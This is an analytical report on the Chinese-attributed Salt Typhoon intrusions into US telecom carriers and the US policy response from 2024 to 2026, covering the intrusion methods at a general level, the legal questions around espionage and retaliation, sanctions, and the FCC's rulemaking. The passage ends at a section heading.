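# The US response to the Salt Typhoon telecom intrusions and the calls for offensive retaliation

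## The intrusions and the choices open to a government that is spied on

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2024 journalists and officials disclosed that the group had broken into at least nine American phone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen Technologies. The hackers copied the call records of more than a million people, captured audio from some calls, and obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that US authorities were wiretapping. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, called the breach the "worst telecom hack in our nation's history". China denies involvement.

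The Salt Typhoon intrusions were cyber espionage, which means breaking into computer systems to collect information without disrupting them. No public evidence shows that the intruders shut anything down. The US government responded mainly with technical guidance, advisories and narrow sanctions. Some officials and legislators thought this far too weak and called for offensive cyber operations, in which a state disrupts, degrades or destroys something in another party's network. Whether they were right depends partly on what the intruders did and partly on what a government that is spied on can lawfully and usefully do in response. Much of this is secret. Government advisories are the most reliable part of the public record, and newspaper stories that rest on unnamed officials are the least reliable.

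### How the breaches came to light

On 27 August 2024 the Washington Post reported that hackers backed by the Chinese government had entered at least two major US internet providers, with millions of customers between them, and several smaller ones. Its sources spoke of "separate campaigns", according to the story's opening as reposted on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. The Wall Street Journal made the name Salt Typhoon public a month later. According to the Journal's account, as summarised by Mendoza (2024) in *China-linked hackers target US internet providers*, the group wanted a foothold in US broadband networks, either to take sensitive data or to launch damaging attacks. Investigators had evidently not yet settled on a motive.

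On 5 October the Journal made the more serious disclosure that the intruders had reached the carriers' lawful intercept systems. Carriers use these systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and a 1994 statute, CALEA, requires US carriers to build their networks so that such taps are possible. Later that month Donald Trump's presidential campaign learned that the hackers might have targeted his phone and that of his running mate, JD Vance. The hackers also targeted staff of Kamala Harris's campaign.

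Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, told reporters on 4 December that Salt Typhoon had hit at least eight US telecom and telecom infrastructure firms and dozens of companies worldwide. TRT World reported that she also warned of a risk of "ongoing compromise". On 27 December she added a ninth US firm, which had come to light after the government gave carriers a guide to hunting for the intruders. Nine is a minimum, because firms that had not yet looked for the intruders may also have been breached.

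Much larger numbers appeared in August 2025, and they measure different things. Brett Leatherman, who led the FBI's cyber division, said that the campaign had reached some 80 countries and that the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations. According to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), the FBI told those organisations that the group "had interest" in their systems, which falls well short of a breach. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reported more than 200 targeted US companies, while Nusca (2025), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe*, wrote more loosely of hundreds of companies and organisations "affected". Leatherman said the campaign began in 2019 or earlier, but his own bureau, in an advisory issued the same day, said the activity had been under way since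 at least 2021.

In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite federal efforts to remove them. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. This at most suggests that the firm was involved, since internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about its contents.

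### How the intruders worked

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, gives the fullest public description of the method. Agencies from twelve other countries also signed it. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian bodies and companies defend their networks.

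The intruders targeted routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. They got in through published flaws in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. One of the Cisco flaws dates from 2018, and Defense One reported that many telecom companies had never installed the available patches. Some devices had passwords as weak as "cisco". The agencies had not seen the intruders use a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about.

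Once on a router, the intruders changed its settings to accept their connections and opened extra channels for remote login. They then recorded network administrators' login traffic. Some equipment sent or stored passwords with little protection, so the recordings gave the group credentials for other machines. Carriers also configure their networks to trust certain neighbours, so the intruders could use a compromised router at a firm of no interest to Chinese intelligence to get into one that was of interest. They collected data with the routers' own functions for copying traffic, which engineers normally use to diagnose faults, and sent it out through ordinary connections between providers, where heavy traffic hid it.

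According to press accounts, the intruders took over a high-level network management account at AT&T that lacked two-factor authentication, and from inside its network they could reach more than 100,000 routers.

Removing the intruders is hard. According to the agencies, the group often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed it, so a partial clean-up could warn it and prompt it to hide elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* quotes Leatherman as telling the Washington Post, "Just because it was secure six months ago does not mean it ..."

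The agencies wrote in the advisory that the activity they describe only "partially overlaps" with what the security industry calls Salt Typhoon, and they declined to adopt the name. They linked the activity to three Chinese companies that sell cyber services to units of both the MSS and the People's Liberation Army. One of these, Sichuan Juxinhe, had been under US sanctions since January 2025. The agencies also called the intruders' first point of entry "a critical information gap", so the public account of how the breaches began is incomplete.

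Some accounts of Salt Typhoon fill part of that gap by citing a flaw in Versa Director, a program that internet providers use to manage wide-area networks. These accounts probably confuse two groups. Lumen's research team discovered the exploitation of the Versa flaw and attributed it, with "moderate confidence", to Volt Typhoon, a separate Chinese state group. Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Exploited Bug to Compromise Internet Companies, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2024) reports that the campaign had begun by 12 June 2024 and that Lumen counted four US victims and one Indian victim. The flaw was a zero-day, which does not fit the pattern that the agencies described for the telecom intrusions. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that Lumen repeated the attribution in October 2026, listing the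 Versa flaw among several that Volt Typhoon had exploited through a covert relay network.

The Post's story of 27 August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) appears to have reprinted, probably caused the mix-up by covering Lumen's findings together with other breaches of internet providers. Lumen's attribution could still be wrong, but no public evidence supports the alternative.

### What they took

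Most of the data taken was metadata, which shows who called whom, when, for how long and from where. It came from over a million users, many in the Washington area, and Neuberger said that a "large number" of the people whose data the group accessed directly were "government targets of interest". Metadata does not include what was said, but in bulk it can show who an official's contacts are, where she spends her evenings and which colleague she calls before a decision.

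The group took audio from a much smaller set of people. The October 2024 warnings to the campaigns were about phones the hackers might have reached, but by July 2025 Senator Wyden's office (2025) was stating as fact that the group had "tapped the calls" of Trump, Vance and scores of federal officials. No public document establishes whose calls the intruders recorded or for how long.

They also copied material useful for further break-ins. Between January and March 2024 the group took configuration files belonging to other US government and infrastructure organizations, including at least two state agencies, according to a declassified Department of Homeland Security memo that Defense One described. The memo also included details of a breach of one state's National Guard systems.

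The wiretap lists matter for counterintelligence, because watching foreign spies depends on their not knowing that they have been found. If the MSS can read the list of tapped numbers, it can check whether its own officers are on it. Those who are can leave the country, stop communicating or use the tapped line to feed false information to the FBI, while the others can work with more confidence. The list could also expose sources, because an analyst may be able to work out who told the Americans about a given number. US officials told reporters that the information would help China learn which of its spies the United States had identified. Matthew Pines of the security company SentinelOne guessed that the MSS had likely obtained the targets of secret national security surveillance as well as those of criminal wiretaps, but no official has confirmed this.

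The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded from the intrusions that a system built to let the police listen will also attract anyone else who wants to listen. CALEA requires every carrier to have such a system, but having one does not mean the carrier guards it well.

### The warning that CISA withheld

In June 2022, before the intrusions became public, independent experts finished a 111-page study that the government had paid for, CISA's *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*. They found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks and thought it "not yet widely understood" that an attacker could compromise those networks from anywhere in the world. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, a Reuters story, quotes their description of the situation as "perilous and untenable".

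The public first saw the study on 19 November 2026, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, released a redacted copy. According to its court complaint, EPIC (2025), the group had requested the study on 12 March 2024 and sued in June 2025. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said in *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey* that he had first requested it in July 2022 and that CISA had let his staff read it at its office in the autumn of 2023. He blocked Plankey's nomination as CISA's director over the matter.

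CISA gave several reasons for its refusal. It invoked a legal privilege for internal deliberations, which Wyden rejected, arguing that the study was technical and did not discuss policy options, as The Record reported. Wyden's argument looks weaker now, since EPIC describes a document that contains recommendations for securing the networks. CISA also told the court that the experts had made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. A CISA spokeswoman said in Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025) that the vulnerabilities dated back to the mid-1990s, which is worrying if they were still open.

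Kevin Briggs, a former senior CISA official who helped commission the study, gave another explanation. He said his superiors feared that the study's criticism of the telecom industry and its calls for regulation would damage the agency's relations with the carriers. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg News story carried by Claims Journal, reports his account.

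It is unclear whether publishing the study would have prevented the intrusions. Wyden says that publication would have given Congress "ample time" to impose mandatory security standards. But the study deals largely with SS7, a protocol that telephone networks use to locate phones and route calls. SS7 dates from a time when only a few trusted companies had access, and it does little to verify who is sending a request. Two former officials told Bloomberg that Salt Typhoon did not enter US networks through SS7, though one said the group had used it for some early reconnaissance. The known way in was through unpatched routers.

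So the study did not predict these break-ins, and fixing SS7 would not have stopped them. Wyden's argument is stronger if made more broadly, since a law that set security standards for carriers might also have covered patching and passwords. That is plausible, though it assumes Congress would have passed such a law within about two years and carriers would have complied quickly. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, replied that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. This is only a partial answer, because the study also covers weaknesses in Diameter, the protocol that took over much of SS7's work in 4G.

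### Spying and preparing to disrupt

Volt Typhoon, the group that Lumen connects to the Versa flaw, also worries US officials because they believe it engages in pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system so that it can be disrupted later. Krebs on Security (2024) described the group's purpose as laying the groundwork to cut communications between the United States and Asia during a future conflict with China. The group's more recent targets are consistent with that purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which drew on other outlets' coverage of Lumen's research, reported that most were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*,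 cited unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities had also been affected.

Governments treat espionage differently from force and coercion, and the law gives them some reason to. No treaty bans espionage in peacetime. States punish the spies they catch under their own criminal law, and most of them run spies abroad. The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and customary international law forbids one state to coerce another in its internal affairs. Copying call records is neither force nor coercion. Lawyers still argue over whether entering a computer on another state's territory breaches that state's sovereignty even when it causes no damage, and Britain and France have taken opposite positions.

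The dispute over whether espionage is unlawful affects how a victim may respond. International law lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that become permissible as a proportionate response to another state's unlawful act. They must stop short of force and aim to end the wrong. If espionage is not unlawful, the victim has no right to countermeasures and may take only unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or restricting trade. An American operation that wrecked the servers of an MSS contractor would then need some other justification.

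Pre-positioning is harder to classify than officials' language suggests. Using a hidden foothold to black out a city could count as a use of force, and perhaps as an armed attack that triggers a right of self-defence, but merely holding the foothold probably counts as neither. Governments still react more strongly to pre-positioning than to spying, because a target such as a water plant holds few secrets worth stealing, so sabotage is the most likely reason to break in. But the same access can serve both purposes. A Lumen researcher thought that the Versa intruders, whom his company identified as Volt Typhoon, had targeted internet companies to watch their customers. A group that controls a carrier's routers in order to spy could also turn them off. The distinction between Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon therefore rests largely on what analysts infer about intent from their targets.

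The United States also tries to distinguish between two kinds of espionage. In practice, it accepts that governments spy on one another for national security, but it objects to stealing trade secrets to benefit companies. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such commercial theft through computer networks. The telecom intrusions targeted officials and wiretaps, which makes them traditional national security espionage.

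### Deterrence and the range of responses

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an act is not worth attempting. In crude terms, spying is worthwhile for an intelligence service when *p* × *G* is greater than *q* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *G* is the value of what it yields, *q* is the chance that the victim retaliates, and *C* is the harm that the retaliation does. Deterrence by denial lowers *p*, for instance by patching routers, and makes the operation more expensive to run. Deterrence by punishment raises *q* and *C*. All four numbers are the spy's estimates, so a secret reprisal deters only if its target notices it and connects it with the offence.

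In the Salt Typhoon case, the chance of success (*p*) was high because old flaws had not been fixed, and the gain (*G*) was very high because the wiretap lists alone would justify a large effort. To deter the intrusions, a threat of punishment would have had to outweigh both.

US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has followed a third approach, called persistent engagement, since 2018. It assumes that threats work poorly against activity below the level of war, because hostile hackers are at work every day and no single intrusion seems worth a crisis. The command therefore tries to disrupt hackers continuously and at their source, including in foreign networks. Its operators do not have to wait for a provocation, and the approach can succeed even if Chinese leaders do not change their minds, as long as Chinese hackers must spend time rebuilding what they lose. Retaliation is meant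 to punish an attacker for something it has already done. A politician who asks the country to "go on offense" may mean either approach.

Most of a government's options involve no offensive operation. The quietest is a private protest, which leaves the other side room to back down but is invisible to outsiders. Attribution, publicly stating who carried out an intrusion, lets allies and victims act on the information but shows the intruder some of what investigators know. Prosecutors can indict individual hackers, who seldom face trial if they stay in China. Financial sanctions freeze assets within US reach and bar Americans from dealing with the target, which hurts a trading company more than a contractor that sells only to Chinese agencies. Trade measures such as export controls, licence revocations and tariffs can impose far larger costs, but they invite similar measures against American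 firms.

A government can carry out cyber disruption under a domestic court's authority or through a military or intelligence operation abroad. The US combined disruption with sanctions and a public advisory in its response to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing contractor that US officials tie to state hacking other than the telecom breaches. The FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices in September 2024, and the Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025. In October 2026 the Justice Department seized seven internet domains under a warrant, on the same day that US and allied agencies issued a public advisory about the company's role. Zhang (2026), in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*, noted that the department had announced no criminal charges against the firm. Companies have far less freedom than the state,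 because a private counter-intrusion, or hack back, generally breaks the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, even when the company is chasing its own stolen data.

The most extreme option is military force. Since 2011 the United States has publicly reserved the right to use it in response to hostile acts in cyberspace, but the UN Charter permits self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and the theft of call records and wiretap lists falls far short of one.

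## The Biden administration's response, 2024 to January 2025

President Biden left office less than five months after the Washington Post's first story. His administration took most of its public action on Salt Typhoon in its last seven weeks, after the election. It advised carriers on securing their networks, opened a case against a Chinese telecom company, reinterpreted a wiretapping law and sanctioned one contractor.

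### Investigation and briefings

A senior FBI official told reporters in early December that the bureau had begun investigating the US intrusions about six months earlier, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). That puts the start around June, well before the first press report. The FBI and CISA confirmed the investigation on 25 October in a joint statement, quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, that blamed "actors affiliated with the People's Republic of China". Newspapers had already reported the breach of the wiretap systems. In DFRLab's *The Eight Body Problem* (2024), a collection of comments from specialists at the Atlantic Council and elsewhere, the editors wrote that the public had learned of the campaign through "leaks and press releases (hard to call them announcements)".

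The White House also convened a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, through which agencies share information and divide up work after a serious incident. The legal basis for these groups is a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, and no statute requires a president to form or announce one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), this was the fourth publicly known group. It met daily, so the government was treating the breaches as a major incident even while it said little about them.

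On 4 December Anne Neuberger and other officials briefed the press, and agencies gave all senators a classified briefing that afternoon. Neuberger said that no carrier had yet fully removed the intruders and that officials did not believe any classified communications had leaked. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a senior official also told reporters that the campaign's purpose was espionage but that China might use it to disrupt networks in a crisis or conflict.

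The FBI, the director of national intelligence, the FCC's chairwoman, the National Security Council and CISA took part in the Senate briefing. Ron Wyden told reporters afterwards that he was working on legislation, VOA reported. On 10 December he released a draft bill that would have made the FCC set security requirements for carriers and required annual tests. Senators at a public hearing the next day also talked mainly about defence. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "we must plug any vulnerabilities in communications networks", according to Insurance Journal (2024), and Ben Ray Luján, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said much about the damage remained unknown. The briefing, draft bill and hearing placed no binding requirements on carriers.

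### Guidance without force of law

CISA, the NSA and the FBI published their guidance for carriers with agencies from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Accounts such as Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks* date it to 4 December, though the Associated Press (2024) reported that it came out the day before. According to Channel Futures' *'Mind-Boggling' Salt Typhoon Attack Draws Worry, Potential Legislation*, the advice to engineers included keeping the master copy of each router's settings in a central store rather than relying on the copy on the router. The intruders had worked by changing those settings. An engineer can spot such changes by comparing the router's settings with a clean master copy, unless the intruder has also reached the central store.

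In a briefing on 27 December, Neuberger described this hardening guide and its companion, the hunting guide that led to the discovery of the ninth victim (transcript in White House, 2024). She wanted carriers to segment their networks, so that an intruder in one part could not move through the rest, and to protect the channels administrators use to control equipment. The government could offer this advice without new legal authority, but carriers were free to ignore it.

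The government also advised people who used the networks. The Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer told staff in November to prefer Microsoft Teams and to be careful with phone calls and text messages, according to Biometric Update's *Salt Typhoon hacks expose US telecom; government steps up response*. The FBI encouraged the public to use encrypted messaging. CISA issued advice to senior officials on 18 December, a date given in 2LT's *9th US telecom firm identified in Chinese hacking campaign* (2025). Encryption protects what people write or say even when an intruder controls the carrier's equipment, though it hides much less about who is in touch with whom. It was probably the quickest protection available, because it did not require the carriers to secure their networks first.

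By late December the administration had concluded that advice was not enough. With 24 days left in the term, Neuberger told reporters that "voluntary cybersecurity practices are inadequate" against Chinese, Russian and Iranian hacking of critical infrastructure. She said the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, was reviewing government contracts to see whether they could require better security from suppliers. Telecom chief executives had also agreed to a 60-day project with government experts to document the most effective fixes. She announced no results from either effort.

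Neuberger also said British officials had told her they thought their own telecom security rules would have helped them find and contain the intruders faster, though they did not claim the rules would have prevented the intrusions. Their view is believable given how long the group stayed inside American networks.

### The case against China Telecom

In the week before 16 December, the Commerce Department took the administration's first step aimed at a Chinese company. It notified China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of one of China's largest state-owned carriers, of a preliminary finding that the company's presence in American networks and its cloud services posed a national security risk. The department gave the company 30 days to respond.

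The New York Times' *Biden Administration Takes First Step to Retaliate Against China Over Hack* first reported the Commerce Department's notice and called it a response to the telecom intrusions. Neuberger confirmed the connection on 27 December, when she said "let's hold the Chinese accountable for this" and then pointed to the Commerce action. But the reported grounds for the notice were the risks of China Telecom's own business. A source told Shepardson and Alper (2024), in *Washington moves to boost crackdown on China Telecom's US unit, source says*, that officials feared the company could use its cloud and internet business to pass American data to Beijing. No account of the notice mentions an accusation that China Telecom took part in the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

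The legal basis for the notice was probably Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions that expose the country to a foreign adversary. On 5 December the department had issued a final rule on how it investigates such transactions, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Final Rule to Formalize ICTS Program* (2024). The timing and subject fit, but no public document confirms that the order was the basis.

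In October 2021 the FCC revoked China Telecom's licence to provide ordinary phone service. Data Center Dynamics' *US Commerce Department pushes ahead with ban on China Telecom* notes that the revocation survived an appeal. It was still the only binding decision against the company in December 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed to go further. The New York Times expected the Trump administration to make the decision on a final ban. Some press summaries overstated the proposal by saying the government was "banning" the company's remaining operations.

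The practical effect was therefore small. The New York Times thought even a completed ban would have a more symbolic than financial effect, and CBS News' *U.S. begins to retaliate against China over hack of telecom networks* called the impact unclear because the company had already lost its phone business. A ban could still have had some defensive value by removing Chinese-run equipment from places where American networks connect. As retaliation, it was poorly targeted, because the MSS had run the espionage but the ban would have hurt a commercial carrier.

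### The review board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, was the body best placed to explain publicly how the breaches had happened. A presidential order had created it, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. Like plane crash investigators, the board established what went wrong and recommended changes, but could not order anyone to make them. Its latest report had dealt with a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

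The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to review any incident for which the government formed a coordination group, but the Biden administration had not always followed that rule. The board did not review Russia's SolarWinds campaign or the 2021 breach of Microsoft Exchange servers. The press reported in October 2024 that the board would review the telecom breaches, but as of 23 January 2025 the Congressional Research Service knew of no official announcement or timetable.

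The board published nothing on Salt Typhoon before the Trump administration dissolved it on 20 January. An independent inquiry might have established how the intruders first got in, which US agencies still could not explain in August 2025. Congress might also have learned which carriers had neglected basic precautions.

### The FCC's reading of the wiretap law

The FCC was the only agency that tried to impose a general legal duty on carriers. In early December, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, sent her fellow commissioners a draft ruling, which the agency summarised in its *Fact Sheet*. The commission adopted the ruling on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, and it took effect immediately.

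The ruling rested on section 105 of CALEA. That section says a carrier "shall ensure" that interceptions carried out within its switching premises can be activated only with a court order or other lawful authority, and with the involvement of one of its employees. Congress wrote it in 1994 largely to stop police officers from switching on taps by themselves. Rosenworcel's majority reasoned that a carrier that must ensure only lawful interceptions must also keep out foreign spies. It then extended the duty from the wiretap equipment to the management of the whole network, because an intruder can enter through an office computer or a supplier and work towards the wiretap system.

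In November 2025, a new FCC majority rescinded the ruling in an order titled *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). According to the order, the earlier commission had thought carriers "unlikely" to meet the duty without certain basic practices, including changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, and requiring two-factor authentication. It had also thought that failing to patch known flaws would appear to breach the duty. These practices closely match the known weaknesses behind the intrusions, including the unpatched routers and the powerful AT&T account without two-factor authentication.

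Alongside the ruling, the FCC proposed detailed rules that would have required carriers, broadcasters, satellite operators and many other communications companies to write and follow plans for managing cybersecurity risks, and to certify each year that they had done so. The proposal was open to public comment. The FCC later acknowledged in the Federal Register that neither the ruling nor the proposal had ever been published there, a step that normally starts the comment period.

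How much the ruling could have changed is disputed. The later FCC majority argued that the commission may enforce CALEA only through rules it has formally adopted, and that without such rules enforcement belongs to the courts. That majority was justifying a repeal, so its account is partisan. But American Action Forum's *FCC May Be Overstepping on Cybersecurity* likewise described a declaratory ruling as an agency's interpretation of existing law and not a binding rule. Even on a favourable view, the ruling set no deadline and the detailed requirements had yet to come, so although it exposed negligent carriers to more legal risk, it could not secure their networks by 20 January.

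Brendan Carr, the Republican commissioner about to become chairman, opposed the FCC's measures, so they had little chance of surviving. Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, later told CyberScoop that they were "the only meaningful regulatory response to Salt Typhoon that I've seen". Both could be right about their main point. The FCC had found the most direct way to fix the weaknesses the intruders used, but it acted too late for the fix to last.

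### Sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe

On 17 January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a cybersecurity company in Sichuan province. It said in *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) that the firm had "direct involvement" in exploiting the US carriers and that the MSS had strong ties with it, but it did not publish the evidence. The sanctions came 143 days after the Post's story of 27 August 2024 and three days before Biden left office.

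The Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe under Executive Order 13694, which dates from 2015 and which Biden had just amended. It used a clause covering foreign cyber activity that threatens US security or the economy and that harms computers supporting critical infrastructure or compromises the services they provide. As far as anyone outside government can tell, the intrusions were espionage, and no public evidence shows that they interrupted phone service, so the Treasury presumably counted tampering with a carrier's routers as harm.

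On the same day, the Treasury also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to the MSS, over a separate breach of its own computers. Intruders in that breach reached files belonging to Secretary Janet Yellen. The Treasury sanctioned Yin under a different clause of the order, on unauthorised access to computers, and did not accuse him of involvement in the telecom intrusions. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless described both targets as sanctioned over Salt Typhoon, and other accounts repeat the mistake. The Biden administration sanctioned one company and no individuals over the telecom breaches.

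A designation freezes the target's assets and bars Americans from dealing with it or with any company it owns half or more of. The Treasury can fine violators even if they did not know they were breaking the rules, and foreign banks that deal with the target risk sanctions themselves.

Such measures can ruin a firm that exports goods or borrows in dollars. But a Chinese intelligence service can pay its contractor in yuan through a Chinese bank, and the contractor may have no American assets to freeze. The contractor loses lawful access to American software and cloud services, though it may be able to get them through an intermediary. It will also have more trouble winning commercial clients abroad or attracting foreign investors. If sanctions on the company hurt its business, its managers can start another one, which the US government must then identify. No public figures show what Sichuan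 Juxinhe owned or earned in the United States, so its loss is unknown.

The designation may have been more useful as publicity. It showed other companies whom to avoid and gave investigators in allied countries a name to pursue. A senior official told CNN (2025) the aim was to "impose real costs". John Hultquist, chief analyst at the security firm Mandiant, told CNN that the hackers were "unlikely to be entirely deterred", though he thought it worthwhile to expose them and make their work harder. The Treasury said in its release that the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, not to punish.

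The State Department also offered a reward of up to $10 million for information on people who hack US critical infrastructure for a foreign government (Tarabay, 2025, *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*). The offer did not name anyone from the telecom case.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In early January 2025 the Defense Department added Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several other large firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", a step that some accounts also count as retaliation for Salt Typhoon. American firms that deal with listed companies can lose future government contracts, so the step put far more money at risk than anything the administration did to Sichuan Juxinhe.

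The January listing of Tencent and CATL was most likely a routine update that came at a tense moment, and there is little evidence connecting it to the telecom breaches. A defence law for the 2021 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to update the list every year, and companies are listed for ties to China's military or its military-industrial policy. No known statement by a US official presents the listing as a response to the breaches or accuses either company of taking part in them. The best argument for a link is Neuberger's promise on 27 December that further actions would follow "over the next month", but she was referring to steps similar to the China Telecom case, and the sanctions of 17 January fit that promise at least as well.

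### Why officials stopped there

Officials gave no full public explanation for not going further. Neuberger came closest on 27 December, when she called defensible networks "the first step". She said that she had led both offensive and defensive operations, and that the carriers' networks were not fit to withstand an opponent as capable as China. On this view, a reprisal would have been premature while Chinese hackers could still get back in through the same weaknesses, though she did not rule one out.

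Uncertainty about the extent of the damage may also have affected the administration's response, because it made a proportionate response harder to choose. The intruders had erased logs, and many companies had not kept adequate ones, so Neuberger expected that some details of the campaign's scale would never be known. She estimated that the group had collected the calls and texts of probably fewer than 100 people but had tracked the locations of far more.

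US diplomats privately complained to their Chinese counterparts that the scope and scale of the telecom hacks were excessive, CNN reported, and China rejected the evidence. A complaint about scale does not rule out smaller-scale spying of the kind the United States also carries out. According to the Chinese embassy, Xi Jinping told Biden when they met in Lima in November 2024 that no evidence supported claims of Chinese cyberattacks. No known account of these exchanges describes a specific threat of consequences if the spying continued.

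### Was the response muted?

"Muted" is a fair and perhaps generous description of the penalties that the United States visibly imposed on China. The administration sanctioned one contractor and left a ban on China Telecom unfinished. It announced no indictments over the telecom breaches and expelled no diplomats. Its response to Russia's SolarWinds espionage was much harsher. In April 2021 Biden expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology companies, although he was also responding to Russian interference in the 2020 election.

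The Salt Typhoon measures look less weak than earlier US responses to Chinese espionage because they included sanctions on a contractor for national security espionage. In 2015 the Obama administration imposed no sanctions over the theft of millions of federal personnel files, which American officials attributed to China. In 2021 the Biden administration publicly blamed the MSS for the breach of Microsoft Exchange servers but sanctioned no one for it.

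The 143 days the Treasury took to impose sanctions was not unusually slow either. The SolarWinds sanctions came 123 days after that breach became public, and investigators in that case also had many victims to work through. Counting from the FBI and CISA's joint statement of 25 October, the Treasury took 84 days. The delay in defence was more damaging. Officials asked for mandatory standards only in December, and the FCC adopted its ruling in the last week of the term. An earlier start would have given the commission time to turn that ruling into enforceable rules, though a new majority could still have repealed them.

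The largest uncertainty is whether the United States retaliated covertly. Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies could have disrupted the hackers' servers or broken into the contractors' networks without telling the public. In November 2024 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on television that the United States would "go into their networks and give as good as we got", according to CBS News. Himes had access to classified briefings, but he was speaking about the future. In December Mike Waltz, Trump's choice for national security adviser, said that the country needed to "start going on offense", which suggests that he at least knew of no serious effort. Neither remark establishes whether an operation took place, and the absence of a public reprisal does not rule out a secret one.

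## The Trump administration's response and the trade truce with China

Donald Trump had reportedly been a target of the telecom intrusions when he took office on 20 January 2025, and his national security adviser wanted to go on the offensive. By late November 2026, his administration had announced no penalty against anyone in China for the intrusions. According to the Financial Times, officials had planned to sanction the MSS itself but put the plan on hold to protect a trade truce with Beijing. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and no published document confirms their account, but it fits much of what the administration did before and afterwards.

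### The review board and the carrier rules

On Trump's first day, Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, and cited misuse of resources. This was the new administration's first decision to affect the Salt Typhoon case, though it probably had little to do with the intrusions. A new president may reasonably want his own people on such a board, and critics had long objected that some members worked for companies with a stake in its findings. Appointing new members would have met both concerns, but no inquiry into Salt Typhoon under a new membership has become public.

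The FCC's Republican majority voted two to one on 20 November 2025 to rescind the commission's carrier security ruling and drop the detailed rules proposed alongside it. The majority argued mainly that section 105 of CALEA deals only with wiretaps and does not let the commission regulate the security of whole networks. Brendan Carr, by then the chairman, also thought the ruling too vague to help. The carriers, whose trade associations had asked for the repeal, had told the FCC that they were patching vulnerable equipment faster, tightening access controls and closing unneeded outbound connections. Carr preferred this sort of cooperation, backed by narrower rules for particular risks such as undersea cables.

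Anna Gomez, the Democrat who dissented, replied that carriers had already been cooperating voluntarily when Salt Typhoon got into their networks. The majority's legal argument was reasonable, but her objection to the policy is hard to answer. The commission already had a proposal for rules that it could have properly adopted to replace the doubtful ruling, but it withdrew both the ruling and the proposal. Outsiders cannot check whether the carriers kept their promises.

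There is no evidence that the vote, which came three weeks after the trade truce, was part of the same bargain. Carr had opposed the ruling in January, months before the truce, and the repeal pleased American carriers. Job cuts at CISA also had domestic causes. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that the agency lost more than a third of its staff to buyouts and layoffs in 2025. These decisions made US networks easier to spy on than they might have been, but they are weak evidence of how the administration wanted to treat China.

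### Trump's remark and the August advisory

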